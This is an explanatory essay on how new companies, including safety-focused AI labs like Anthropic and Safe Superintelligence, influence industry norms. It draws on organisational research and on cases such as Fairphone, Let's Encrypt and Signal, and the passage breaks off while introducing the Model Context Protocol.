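# How new entrants, including safety-focused AI companies, shape industry norms

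## What an industry norm is, and what counts as changing one

An industry norm is a practice that companies in an industry expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. A company that departs from the norm has to explain why. Norms change after accidents, new laws and changes in cost. Less often, they change because of a new entrant, a company that has recently joined the industry and competes with the established companies, or incumbents. Most new entrants adapt to the existing norms. The exceptions matter more than usual in artificial intelligence, because the leaders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have justified the company's existence partly by the effect they expect it to have on its rivals.

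People confuse industry norms with laws, technical standards and companies' stated policies. British shops provide an example of each. By law, a customer whose new kettle does not work can demand the money back, and a court will enforce the demand. The customer's bank card fits every card reader because manufacturers follow a technical standard that sets the dimensions of both. A furniture chain that promises to take back unused goods for a whole year has a stated policy, which binds no other shop and which the chain can rewrite. The norm is to accept returns of sound goods that a customer regrets buying, such as a jumper in the wrong colour. British law does not require this for goods bought over the counter, but most large chains allow it for a few weeks, and a shop that refuses is expected to explain the refusal, usually with a notice by the till.

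A norm needs both a practice and an expectation. Similarly, international lawyers consider a custom binding on states only if governments follow it because they think they must. A recent AI example has the practice but not the expectation. In 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), a critique written soon after leaving Anthropic, the researcher Zarkesh ranks such figures among the most closely guarded information at the leading labs and notes that OpenAI released them with no assurance that anyone else would. For now this is one company's practice, and it will become a norm when rivals that keep their figures secret are expected to explain why.

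Companies mostly follow technical standards without being forced to, since a bank that issued oversized cards would hurt only itself. Safety practices are harder to sustain, because three months of extra testing costs the company that does it and may benefit a company that skips it. A race to the bottom occurs when each company drops costly safeguards because its rivals do. If one company's better practice instead pushes rivals to match it, the competition is called a race to the top. Newcomers in older industries have often spread a file format or a free tool, but that is weak evidence that a newcomer can spread expensive safety practices.

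### The companies

Six developers come up repeatedly in the argument about AI. Each has built, or set out to build, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, with the aim of "solving intelligence" and then applying the solution to other problems. Google bought it in 2014.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and reported $1 billion in commitments from its funders. The founders also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". A company can edit its stated purposes at any time, as it can its stated policies.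 *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement's text on the day it appeared, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely".

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The wording of its legal purpose has since changed. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 incorporation document, which committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the public, the ending is "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version contains the word "safety" or mentions other companies. The promise to improve the rest of the industry comes from Dario Amodei's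 essays and interviews, and no shareholder or court could use the purpose clause to hold Anthropic to it.

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that gave reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for its founding. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are the clearest examples, and OpenAI in 2015 was a partial one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its first research director, left in 2024 and set up Safe Superintelligence with two partners. The company's only goal is to safely develop AI that is smarter than people. Its founders promised that work on safety would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* (Associated Press, 2024). They have kept that promise in at least one respect, since by late August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion but had not yet released a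 product to the public, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026).

The two challengers were both founded in 2023. Elon Musk, who had been one of OpenAI's first co-chairs, launched xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou to pursue human-level AI. DeepSeek has released its main models for anyone to download. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had now joined them.

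"Entrant" and "incumbent" describe a company at a particular time. OpenAI was the entrant in 2015 and an incumbent by the time Anthropic arrived. Anthropic had been in business for two years when xAI and DeepSeek appeared, and by October 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any claim about Anthropic's influence therefore needs a date. A rival that adopted one of its practices in 2023 would have been copying a small challenger, while a rival that did so in 2026 would have been copying one of the industry's leaders. Incumbents have always found it easier to set norms.

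### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the company's theory of its own influence. He argues that a careful company lowers the risk from other developers' models as well as its own in three ways. It publishes safety techniques that other developers can use. It adopts responsible practices that attract the best staff, and sometimes customers and favourable coverage, so rivals copy the practices to stop losing people. It also discloses detailed analyses of the risks, which helps the public and its representatives oversee the whole industry.

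The three routes work under different conditions. A rival can use a published technique without feeling any pressure, and doing so may take very little money or effort. It has reason to match a practice that attracts staff only if it is losing something it values. Disclosure works even if the rival does not want to improve, provided that governments or the public act on what they learn.

Amodei's theory is that a careful company can prove by example that a responsible practice works, then rely on "market-like forces" to spread it. He is not calling for a race in which the careful company finishes a safe system before a careless one finishes a dangerous system. His main evidence is about hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. He compares such effects to Adam Smith's invisible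 hand because they happen implicitly and without central direction, which he thinks is also why people underestimate them. He may be right, but this also makes the effects hard to confirm, because a rival that quietly copies Anthropic looks much the same to outsiders as one that changed for its own reasons. Amodei was also writing as head of a company that had filed a month earlier to sell its shares.

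Amodei concedes that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He and those around him have not been consistent about how much better it works. In a footnote to the essay, he writes that the effect still works "to some extent" for a company that is not in the lead. A month earlier, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, he had called it "hugely more effective" at the frontier; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints the exchange. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, a news report of the same reply, writes that he said the strategy works only at the frontier, which is more than he wrote. Anthropic itself has said something close to that stronger version. Calvin had complained about a company comment that "you can't do safety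 from second place", and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled that one better.

If a company can influence its rivals only from first place, Anthropic's safety mission requires it to lead. If it can also have some influence from third place, leading would give it more influence but also speed up the whole industry. If the gain in influence were small and the increase in speed large, the theory would favour staying third. Amodei doesn't estimate either effect. Zarkesh thinks the company has drifted towards speed, from doubting whether to advance AI capabilities at all, to staying near the frontier without pushing it, to seeing the push as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the early part of that history is second-hand, but others have also accused Anthropic of speeding up. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News,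 2026) reports an estimate that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also listed nine decisions from the previous year that he considered good for safety but disadvantageous to Anthropic. They included support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that the disadvantages were substantial, but suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations had left the company no choice. Even if every item is just as Amodei describes it, the list shows only that Anthropic makes sacrifices for its principles, not that competitors follow. On one item, they seem to have done the reverse. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the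 company.

### Four tests of influence

*Did rivals adopt the practice in words?* This is the easiest of the four questions to answer about a claim of influence, because policies, pledges and job advertisements carry dates. The claim fails if the rival's document came before the entrant's. A later document is consistent with influence but only weak evidence of it, since announcements take little effort.

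*Did their conduct change?* The evidence has to come from occasions when the practice would have made a company act differently, such as by holding back a model, letting in an outside inspector, or turning down a contract. Companies can also adopt a practice in name but leave out the burdensome parts. This nominal adoption is easy to mistake for real adoption, particularly in the first year, before a situation has arisen in which the practice would be difficult to follow.

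*Would they have done it anyway?* An incident may have frightened the whole industry, a government may have been pressing every company in private, or the entrant and its rivals may have drawn on a shared source, such as an academic proposal. Zarkesh reports watching Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns about AI, which is equally what one would expect whether Anthropic had persuaded them or all the labs had been watching their own models grow more dangerous. Dates can again help separate these explanations, as can the reasons rivals gave at the time. Unusual details help too, since a rival's policy that repeats the entrant's peculiar categories or thresholds suggests copying. The question can also lead us to underestimate the entrant's influence. If the government pressed companies because of what the entrant had disclosed, that pressure was one of the routes of influence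 that Amodei describes.

*Did it last once it led to lost sales or delays?* If the practice has never lost anybody a sale or delayed them by a month, the answer is not yet known. The question also applies to the entrant, because rivals can hardly be expected to keep to a practice that its originator has loosened. One of Calvin's complaints was about the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, from which the company had removed its commitment to slow down or stop regardless of what others did.

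An invented case shows how different tests for a change in norms can give very different answers. Wren, a new scooter-hire company, enters a city where Alder, Birch and Cedar already operate. It limits its scooters to 15 kilometres an hour after dark, and within a year all three incumbents announce night limits of their own. Alder changes its software, and its scooters slow down. Birch makes the limit a default that riders can switch off with one tap, and its average night speed does not change. Cedar's scooters also slow down, but its engineers had begun the work six months before Wren arrived, after a rider died and the city council threatened to impose a limit. Two winters later, a cheaper and faster competitor enters the market. Alder drops its limit within a month. Cedar keeps its limit because the council has by then made it a condition of the licence.

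Only two of the three incumbents in the city changed what they did, and only Alder did so because of Wren, though Wren's managers could truthfully tell investors that all three had followed them. Alder dropped the night limit when it began to lose customers over it. Two winters of slower riding may still have prevented some injuries, so Wren's influence was real while it lasted. But if nobody asked Alder to explain its change of mind, the limit had not become a norm. If the council had based its licence condition on accident figures that Wren published, Wren would also deserve some of the credit for Cedar's slower scooters.

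## Why some new companies are copied and others ignored

Wren's three rivals each responded differently to the same night limit. Sociologists and management researchers have tried to explain such differences since the 1980s, mostly by studying fields older than AI, such as law, banking and radio. Few of the practices they studied concerned safety, and many required little of the companies that copied them. Even so, their research gives a fair idea of which newcomers could change an industry.

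### What makes companies alike

In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that managers make their organisations more alike even when they try to change them, because of three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on, such as a dominant customer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who cannot tell what works tend to copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training move between employers and take the same ideas of proper practice with them.

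Amodei's three routes roughly match the pressures DiMaggio and Powell describe. Rivals imitate published techniques, recruits bring professional expectations, and disclosure prompts governments to impose requirements. But Amodei expects competition to account for much of the spread, whereas DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organizations alike. If they are right, Anthropic's influence should depend more on what AI researchers as a profession come to expect, and on what governments demand, than on customers.

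The pressures also affect the entrant. A young AI company hires from the incumbents, buys the same chips and raises money from investors who compare it with them. It probably picks up at least as many habits from its rivals as it passes on.

### Whom companies copy

The idea that uncertain managers copy others doesn't explain whom they copy. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) examines this question using 539 corporate acquisitions from 1988 to 1993, in which each buyer had to choose an investment bank as its adviser. The paper distinguishes three ways of imitating earlier buyers. A company could choose the bank that most others had chosen (frequency imitation) or the bank favoured by companies with certain traits, such as size or success (trait imitation). It could also choose based on how earlier deals had turned out (outcome imitation).

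Buyers used all three kinds of imitation, and each had a separate effect. Other companies' results influenced them only when those results were striking. Uncertainty reliably made buyers more likely to follow the most common choice, but its effect on the other two kinds of imitation was less consistent. According to a summary of the research from Stanford University, when buyers had trouble valuing the target company or judging a bank's skill, they became worse at learning from other companies' results and gave relatively less attention to technical matters such as the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market price.

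A newcomer with an unusual practice starts at a disadvantage. No other company follows the practice yet, so rivals won't copy it for being common. The newcomer's traits also work against it, because companies most often emulate those that are large, prestigious and profitable, according to earlier research reviewed in *Follow the leader (or not)*, a study of chief executives and imitation. To be copied, the practice therefore has to produce striking results, such as a fast-selling product. A good safety practice usually results in an accident not happening, which rivals can easily attribute to luck.

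The acquisitions favored imitation in one respect. A buyer had to hire a bank anyway, so copying a rival's choice added little expense, whereas an AI developer can decline extra safety testing altogether.

### Who can afford to be different

Rank affects a company's willingness to try something unconventional. In 2001 Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman revived an old sociological idea that the middle-ranked members of a profession conform the most (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2001). In this account, members at the bottom have no prospect of advancement to protect. They become more conventional as they rise because they have more to lose, until they reach the very top and feel secure enough to deviate again.

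Phillips and Zuckerman checked this in two markets where an unconventional step could damage a firm's standing with the clients it most wanted. For Silicon Valley law firms, the step was announcing a family law practice, which has little prestige in corporate circles. For stock analysts, it was publishing a recommendation to sell. In both markets, the middle-ranking participants were the least likely to take that step.

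A leading firm can get away with being eccentric more easily than with appearing to change sides. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman (2016), in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied the legal market in Boston, where prestigious corporate firms often handle divorces but avoid representing injured people who sue for damages. Both kinds of work have low status, but corporate clients strongly disapprove of the injury work. They regard it as disloyal because companies like theirs are often the ones being sued.

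These studies measured who departs from convention, not who gets copied, but they suggest where a newcomer should look for its first follower. Mid-ranked rivals have the most reason to wait, while a leader can adopt an unusual practice without anyone doubting its place in the field. Once a leader has adopted the practice, mid-ranked rivals have a respected company to imitate. If AI developers behave like lawyers and stock analysts, persuading one leader would therefore spread a practice more than persuading one lower-ranked company, and perhaps as much as persuading several.

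### From the fringe to the centre

Practices that begin at the edge of an industry sometimes spread to its central companies. Leblebici, Salancik and colleagues (1991), in *Institutional Change and the Transformation of Interorganizational Fields*, studied American radio from 1920 to 1965 and found that new ways of doing business repeatedly began with fringe companies, such as small independent stations and the weaker networks. The central companies adopted these practices later, when competition for advertisers and audiences left them little choice.

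Recorded music on the radio is a simple example. In the 1930s, the big American networks built their schedules around live performances and looked down on records. Small stations that could not afford an orchestra played records and hired someone to talk between them. Around 1950, television drew away radio's national advertisers and much of its evening audience. The established stations then needed cheaper programming, and disc jockeys became standard on American radio.

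The small stations had shown that playing records worked, but the networks adopted the format because television forced them to save money. Otherwise they might have kept their orchestras for another decade. If the small stations had not already tested the format, the networks would have had to find another way to save. Similarly, rivals could ignore a safety practice for years, then adopt it after a serious accident because it is the only tested one available. The comparison fails on cost, because records were cheaper than orchestras, while most safety practices make a product more expensive or delay its release.

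Better evidence on practices that raise costs comes from fair trade, organic food and green electricity. In *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids*, Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009) drew on case studies of these industries and of small-scale lending to the poor. They call small start-ups with a social or environmental purpose Davids, and large incumbents Goliaths. In their model, an industry changes in four stages. Idealists open the market, as the early organic food shops did. Premium incumbents then add a small range, as the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and the Co-op did early with both organic and fair trade goods. The third stage brings more businesslike start-ups with professional investors, such as the American grocer Whole Foods. Mass-market companies come last. By the mid-2000s, Walmart was selling organic food and trying to lower its price.

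The practice usually weakens as incumbents adopt it. Start-ups want strict standards, partly from conviction and partly because a small, demanding niche is less likely to attract a large competitor. Incumbents want a written standard that stays fixed and is easier to meet. By adopting the Rainforest Alliance label, the food company Kraft could enter the market for ethical coffee without the minimum prices, advance payments and long-term contracts that the fair trade label required. The fair trade organisation then relaxed some of its own rules in response to the competition.

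Hockerts and Wüstenhagen think the combination still does more good than either side would alone, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a strict standard covers 1 per cent of the coffee trade, and a standard half as demanding would cover 20 per cent, the weaker one does ten times as much good, assuming that half a practice does half the good. That assumption may hold for coffee growers, who are better off with a smaller premium than with none, but an AI developer that leaves out the difficult parts of a safety test could miss the very failures the test was meant to catch. Their model is also theoretical and draws on other people's cases, mostly in markets where the incumbents eventually followed.

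### Thresholds and tipping points

A practice may fail to spread even when every company in an industry is open to it, because each is waiting for others to go first. Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978, describe this by assigning each company the number of others that must adopt the practice before it will.

In a hypothetical industry of six firms, A to F, firm A will adopt a new practice whatever the others do. B will adopt it once one other firm has, C once two have, and so on up to F, which waits for all five of the others. A adopts first, then B, then C, until all six have adopted it. If B were slightly more cautious and waited for two firms instead of one, A would still adopt the practice, but it would spread no further, because B and C would both be waiting for a second firm and D, E and F would be waiting for more than that.

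Attitudes in the two industries are almost the same. The average threshold is 2.5 in one and about 2.7 in the other, yet six firms adopt the practice in the first and only one does in the second. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that only managers in the first industry cared about the practice. A newcomer's failure to influence anyone is therefore weak evidence that its idea was bad or its rivals were unusually hostile.

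A small intervention can also restart adoption after it stalls. If a regulator made C adopt, B would have the two earlier adopters it needs, and D, E and F would follow in turn. The same would happen if A were so prominent that the others counted it as two firms, which is one way to express Amodei's belief that a leading company has more influence.

The process can also run in reverse. Suppose all six firms in the first industry have adopted the practice, each still applies its original threshold, and A then gives up the practice. F needs five other adopters and now has four, so it stops. That leaves E with three when it needs four, so E stops too, and D, C and B follow in turn. An originator that drops its own practice can undo all of its influence if its rivals kept the practice only because enough others did.

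The threshold model has predicted behaviour well in the laboratory, although real managers do not have a fixed threshold in mind. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed what participants stood to gain until the group's existing norm was bad for most of them. Each person then had to weigh the benefit of breaking with the norm against what they would lose by standing out. Many groups kept the harmful norm, and a threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon it.

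Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment on how many people it takes to overturn a norm, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, group members were paired at random, and both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own pair's answers and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

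The researchers then added confederates, who pushed a different name and never gave it up. Each of five trials compared a group in which confederates made up less than a quarter of the members with one in which they made up a quarter or slightly more. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 per cent were. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one trial, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

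Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be the share needed to change norms in every population, although people often quote it as a rule. In their simulations the share rises if people remember more of their past encounters, and in small groups over short periods it could be anywhere between about 20 and 30 per cent.

An industry with a few large companies differs from these groups in more basic ways. A quarter of six AI developers is one and a half companies, so the percentage has little meaning. The players had equal power and were strangers who met at random, whereas OpenAI and Google know whom they are dealing with and can each affect the market alone. The players also gained by matching one another, while a company can gain by not matching a rival's expensive safeguard. The confederates could hold out indefinitely because they were working for the researchers, but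 a company that holds out has to keep paying its staff and satisfying its investors.

### Two companies with little to sell

These separate lines of research together suggest four conditions for influence, though none of the studies tested them as a set. Rivals must be able to see that the newcomer is succeeding. Copying must be cheap, or at least cheaper than losing customers or staff. Outsiders must be able to inspect the practice. It also helps a great deal to have an ally with power over the whole industry, such as a government or a dominant supplier, that can move companies that would otherwise wait. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Let's Encrypt and Signal made it cheap for others to adopt their encryption, while Tesla's cars were expensive to imitate but its sales were highly visible.

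Fairphone had neither advantage to the same degree. The Amsterdam company, founded in 2013, sells phones that owners can repair with a screwdriver. It pays extra for responsibly mined metals and contributes to better wages at its suppliers. In 2024 it sold roughly 100,000 of the about 1.2 billion phones sold worldwide, fewer than one in ten thousand. It released its sixth-generation phone in June 2025.

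Larger companies have since moved towards Fairphone's practice of supporting phones with software updates for longer. Fairphone updated its second model, released in 2015, for about seven years, when many Android phones received updates for two or three. In August 2023 it promised at least eight years for its fifth model. Google offered seven years on its new Pixel phones that October, and Samsung matched Google the following January. The timing is consistent with Fairphone having influenced them, but both companies had good reason to act without its example. The European Union had adopted rules on repair and updates in June 2023, and several American states were passing right-to-repair laws.

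Fairphone most likely influenced the industry through the European rules. Since June 2025, these have required manufacturers to supply spare parts for seven years after a model leaves the market, and software updates for five. Fairphone had shown that a company could do this and survive, and anyone could check by buying a phone and taking it apart. Fraunhofer IZM, the German institute that led the technical study for the rules, had also assessed the environmental footprint of several Fairphone models. Fairphone therefore plausibly contributed to the rules, but it was hardly their cause, since repair campaigners and environmental groups had wanted something similar for years.

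The law also does not require Fairphone's most distinctive feature, a battery that users can replace themselves. A manufacturer may keep a battery that only a professional can replace if it still holds 80 per cent of its capacity after a thousand charges and the phone is waterproof. The incumbents thus copied or accepted the parts that suited their existing designs, much as Hockerts and Wüstenhagen would predict. They have shown less interest in Fairphone's payments towards a living wage, which add to the cost of every phone and which buyers cannot see in the product.

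Safe Superintelligence has far more money than Fairphone but has produced much less. On its website, it promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while safety "always remains ahead". Rivals might copy its refusal to sell anything before it has built superintelligence.

Investors have noticed SSI, valuing it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, 2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Press reports put the investment at about $5 billion. At the end of August an investor predicted that SSI's first model would appear within days.

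Up to then, the company had given other developers almost nothing to imitate. 机器之心 found no published research from its first two years, and a website that had long consisted of a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. A rival that also wanted to keep safety ahead of capabilities could not find out how Safe Superintelligence does this, or check that it does. According to another Chinese outlet, 智东西 (2026), in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！*, Nvidia got a close look at the confidential research before investing, but the rest of the industry learned nothing from that.

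Other companies can see Sutskever's refusal to sell products, but copying it would be ruinous. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up customers and revenue, and few founders could raise billions on their reputation as he has. Even he may not be able to sustain it. Globes reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a launch.

Nvidia would be a powerful ally for a company trying to spread a practice, because most leading developers depend on its chips. It could in principle favour customers that met a safety standard. But its public interest in Safe Superintelligence concerns computing: 智东西 reports that the two companies have agreed to work together on Nvidia's present and future hardware. A chipmaker also has little reason to encourage anyone to build more slowly.

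If Safe Superintelligence influences its rivals, it may be through a capability. The outside experts Globes consulted believed its model could keep learning after its initial training by updating itself as it reads. They were less sure that the company had made AI any safer. Such a model would be the kind of striking result that Haunschild and Miner found companies copy, and competitors could try to reproduce it without adopting the patient approach that was supposed to come with it.

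## Free tools and open standards

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, some newcomers have changed their industries by giving away the most useful thing they had. Usually, the newcomer first makes a practice nearly free to adopt by supplying the tool and taking over most of the work. Then a company that reaches many people, such as a web host or a messaging service, builds the tool into its own product, so its customers get the practice without choosing it. Once most of the market has it, companies that still lack it have to explain why. A newcomer can start this process with little money or reputation, because people don't need to admire a company to use its free tool.

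### Free certificates for websites

A web certificate is a file confirming that an encryption key belongs to the website named in it. A browser needs one to open an encrypted (HTTPS) connection, which stops anyone between the user and the site, such as the owner of a café's wi-fi, from reading or altering the pages. Certificate authorities, mostly private companies, issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site.

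Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by its founders (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), describes the market they entered. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. A site's operator had to create a key with obscure commands, prove control of the site by hand, install the certificate, and repeat the process when it expired. In 2015, between 55 and 70 per cent of page loads were unencrypted.

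Let's Encrypt automated this work. A program on the web server asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. If the file appears there, the applicant evidently controls the site, and the program receives the certificate, installs it and later renews it. Because no employee takes part, Let's Encrypt can afford to issue certificates for free. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, partly to push site operators to automate renewals. The founders also turned the procedure into an open standard, ACME, that any other certificate authority could use.

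ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, says the service could not have launched without IdenTrust, an established certificate authority. Browsers did not yet recognise Let's Encrypt's signature, so IdenTrust vouched for it with its own.

Web hosts distributed many of the certificates. By 2019 about 200 hosts, including Squarespace and WordPress, had built Let's Encrypt into their services, so many customers who had never heard of certificates received one. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned a million popular sites in August 2017 and signed up with leading hosts as ordinary customers. Among sites outside the 10,000 most popular, 81 per cent of those at Cloudflare had encryption, which Cloudflare switched on automatically and free of charge. The figure was 24 per cent at GoDaddy, which left encryption out of its cheapest website-building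 plan and charged for it on other services. Some owners may have picked Cloudflare because they already cared about security, but a gap that large suggests that price and effort mattered.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020, then levelled off. Firefox's worldwide share has levelled off at about 80 per cent. Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites. Its director, Aas, writes of the growth in encryption, "We can't claim all the credit for that" (*A Note from our Executive Director*, 2025).

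Let's Encrypt probably added only a few percentage points directly to the share of page loads that were encrypted, but it did far more for the millions of small sites that had never had encryption. In January 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined, yet that September it secured only 3.7 per cent of the new encrypted connections made by people testing early versions of Firefox. Much of the web's traffic goes to a few giant sites, which could always afford certificates, and none of the 100 most visited sites used Let's Encrypt until mid-2019.

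Browser warnings better explain why large sites adopted encryption. In early 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and by July 2018 the label covered every unencrypted page. *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) reports that 71 of the top 100 sites used encryption by default by October 2017, up from 37 a year earlier. Schechter managed Chrome's security products and had an interest in the warnings' success. Google was also ranking encrypted sites higher in search results, and encrypted traffic had been rising before the first warning appeared.

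The warnings and the free certificates depended on each other. Google could hardly have told visitors that a village choir's website was insecure if fixing it cost the choir $178 a year, and it helped fund Let's Encrypt as a sponsor. Google strengthened the warnings in October 2026. Chrome now asks users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site they have not visited recently, so owners who still don't use encryption have to explain the warning to new visitors. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026) describes the change as giving people a chance to prevent the exposure that comes with an unencrypted connection.

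Established certificate sellers resisted at first. Their list prices had stayed the same or risen by 2019. Several advertised their paid certificates as safer, and Comodo, one of the largest, tried to register "Let's Encrypt" as its own trademark, as Mirian and colleagues recount. The sellers made more concessions when web hosts were the buyers. In 2016, both Comodo and Symantec began supplying free basic certificates through hosting companies.

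Certificate authorities' votes on industry rules changed even more. They set these rules with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. When the Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) proposed shortening the maximum life of a certificate, Let's Encrypt was the only authority in favour, and 24 voted against. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) proposed a much shorter limit, and 25 authorities voted for it, with none against and five abstaining. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will reach 47 days in 2029, according to a guide by Hicks. Few operators will want to replace certificates by hand every six weeks, so the rule makes automation almost compulsory.

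Let's Encrypt had shown that automation worked on an enormous scale, but the pressure on certificate sellers to adopt it came from browser makers. Apple announced in 2020 that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, although the forum had voted down a similar limit. Google now requires any authority applying for acceptance in Chrome to support automated issuance, according to the announcement quoted in *Upcoming Policy Changes*. On a podcast from Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, a presenter explained the push for automation by saying, "This is now Google telling you." Sellers had little choice but to comply, because a certificate that browsers reject is worthless for a public website.

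### Encryption inside WhatsApp

Signal is a free messaging app from a small American organisation, originally called Open Whisper Systems. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt its messages, so the company carrying them cannot read them. This end-to-end encryption uses the Signal protocol, which Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike designed. The protocol keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so a thief who steals one key cannot use it to read earlier messages and soon loses access to later ones.

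Earlier systems required more of their users. People who encrypted email with PGP had to manage their own keys, and OTR, a system for instant messages, worked only if both people were online. Signal's server stores a supply of public keys for each user, so a phone can automatically encrypt a message to another phone that is switched off.

WhatsApp began adding the Signal protocol in 2014, with help from Signal's developers, and finished in April 2016, when it had over a billion users. Facebook Messenger and Google's Allo adopted the protocol the same year. No standards body had approved it, but *Standardising by running code* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2019) reports that developers interviewed across the field treated it as a standard because it visibly worked and others had already deployed it. Features that had been unusual before Signal, such as protecting past messages after a key is stolen,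 became the minimum for a new secure messaging app.

Adoption by one large company made adoption by the next more likely. At Facebook, a manager wanted the Messenger team to write its own encryption to reach the market sooner, according to Muffett, an engineer on the project. Muffett refused, citing WhatsApp's choice among other reasons, and the team used the same code as WhatsApp. Writing new cryptography is risky even for experts, so reusing the code gave Facebook a safer product and saved it work.

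Signal was less generous to smaller rivals. Its licence let anyone use the code if they published the source code of any product they built with it. WhatsApp, Google and Facebook made separate licensing deals to avoid this, according to a developer of the app ChatSecure. Alan Duric of Wire, another messaging company, told Ermoshina and Musiani that he had asked Marlinspike to review Wire's own version of the protocol and received a demand for 1.5 million, presumably dollars. Threats of legal action followed before the two sides settled. This is Wire's account of a dispute with a competitor, but other developers also complained that Signal withheld documentation. Signal later published specifications, partly because these developers had pressed it to.

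The large services also left out parts of Signal's practice. Allo encrypted messages end to end only in a special private mode, and Messenger kept end-to-end encryption optional until December 2023. Neither they nor WhatsApp matched Signal's limits on metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. When an American grand jury demanded records on two phone numbers in 2016, Signal could supply only the date one account was created and the date it last connected. WhatsApp keeps more metadata. According to a 2021 FBI document, it could give investigators frequently updated records of whom a person was messaging, though not the messages themselves.

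The difference follows from the companies' businesses. WhatsApp did not need to read messages to make money, so encrypting them cost it little revenue. Information about accounts and contacts was more useful to Facebook, its owner. In August 2016, four months after completing the encryption, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some usage data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Signal does not protect metadata perfectly either, and Ermoshina and Musiani list metadata among the problems that secure messaging had yet to solve.

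WhatsApp might well have encrypted its messages without Signal. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had given technology companies a commercial reason to win back users' trust, and Apple had encrypted iMessage with its own design since 2011. Signal's influence is clearest in the quality of the encryption, because without Signal more companies would probably have written their own and made more mistakes.

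### A connector for AI models

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which it released in November 2024. AI models can use this common format to get a description of what an outside tool does, send it a request and receive the result. A company that runs a calendar service, for example, writes one small program called an MCP server. Any AI assistant that supports the format can then look up or add meetings.

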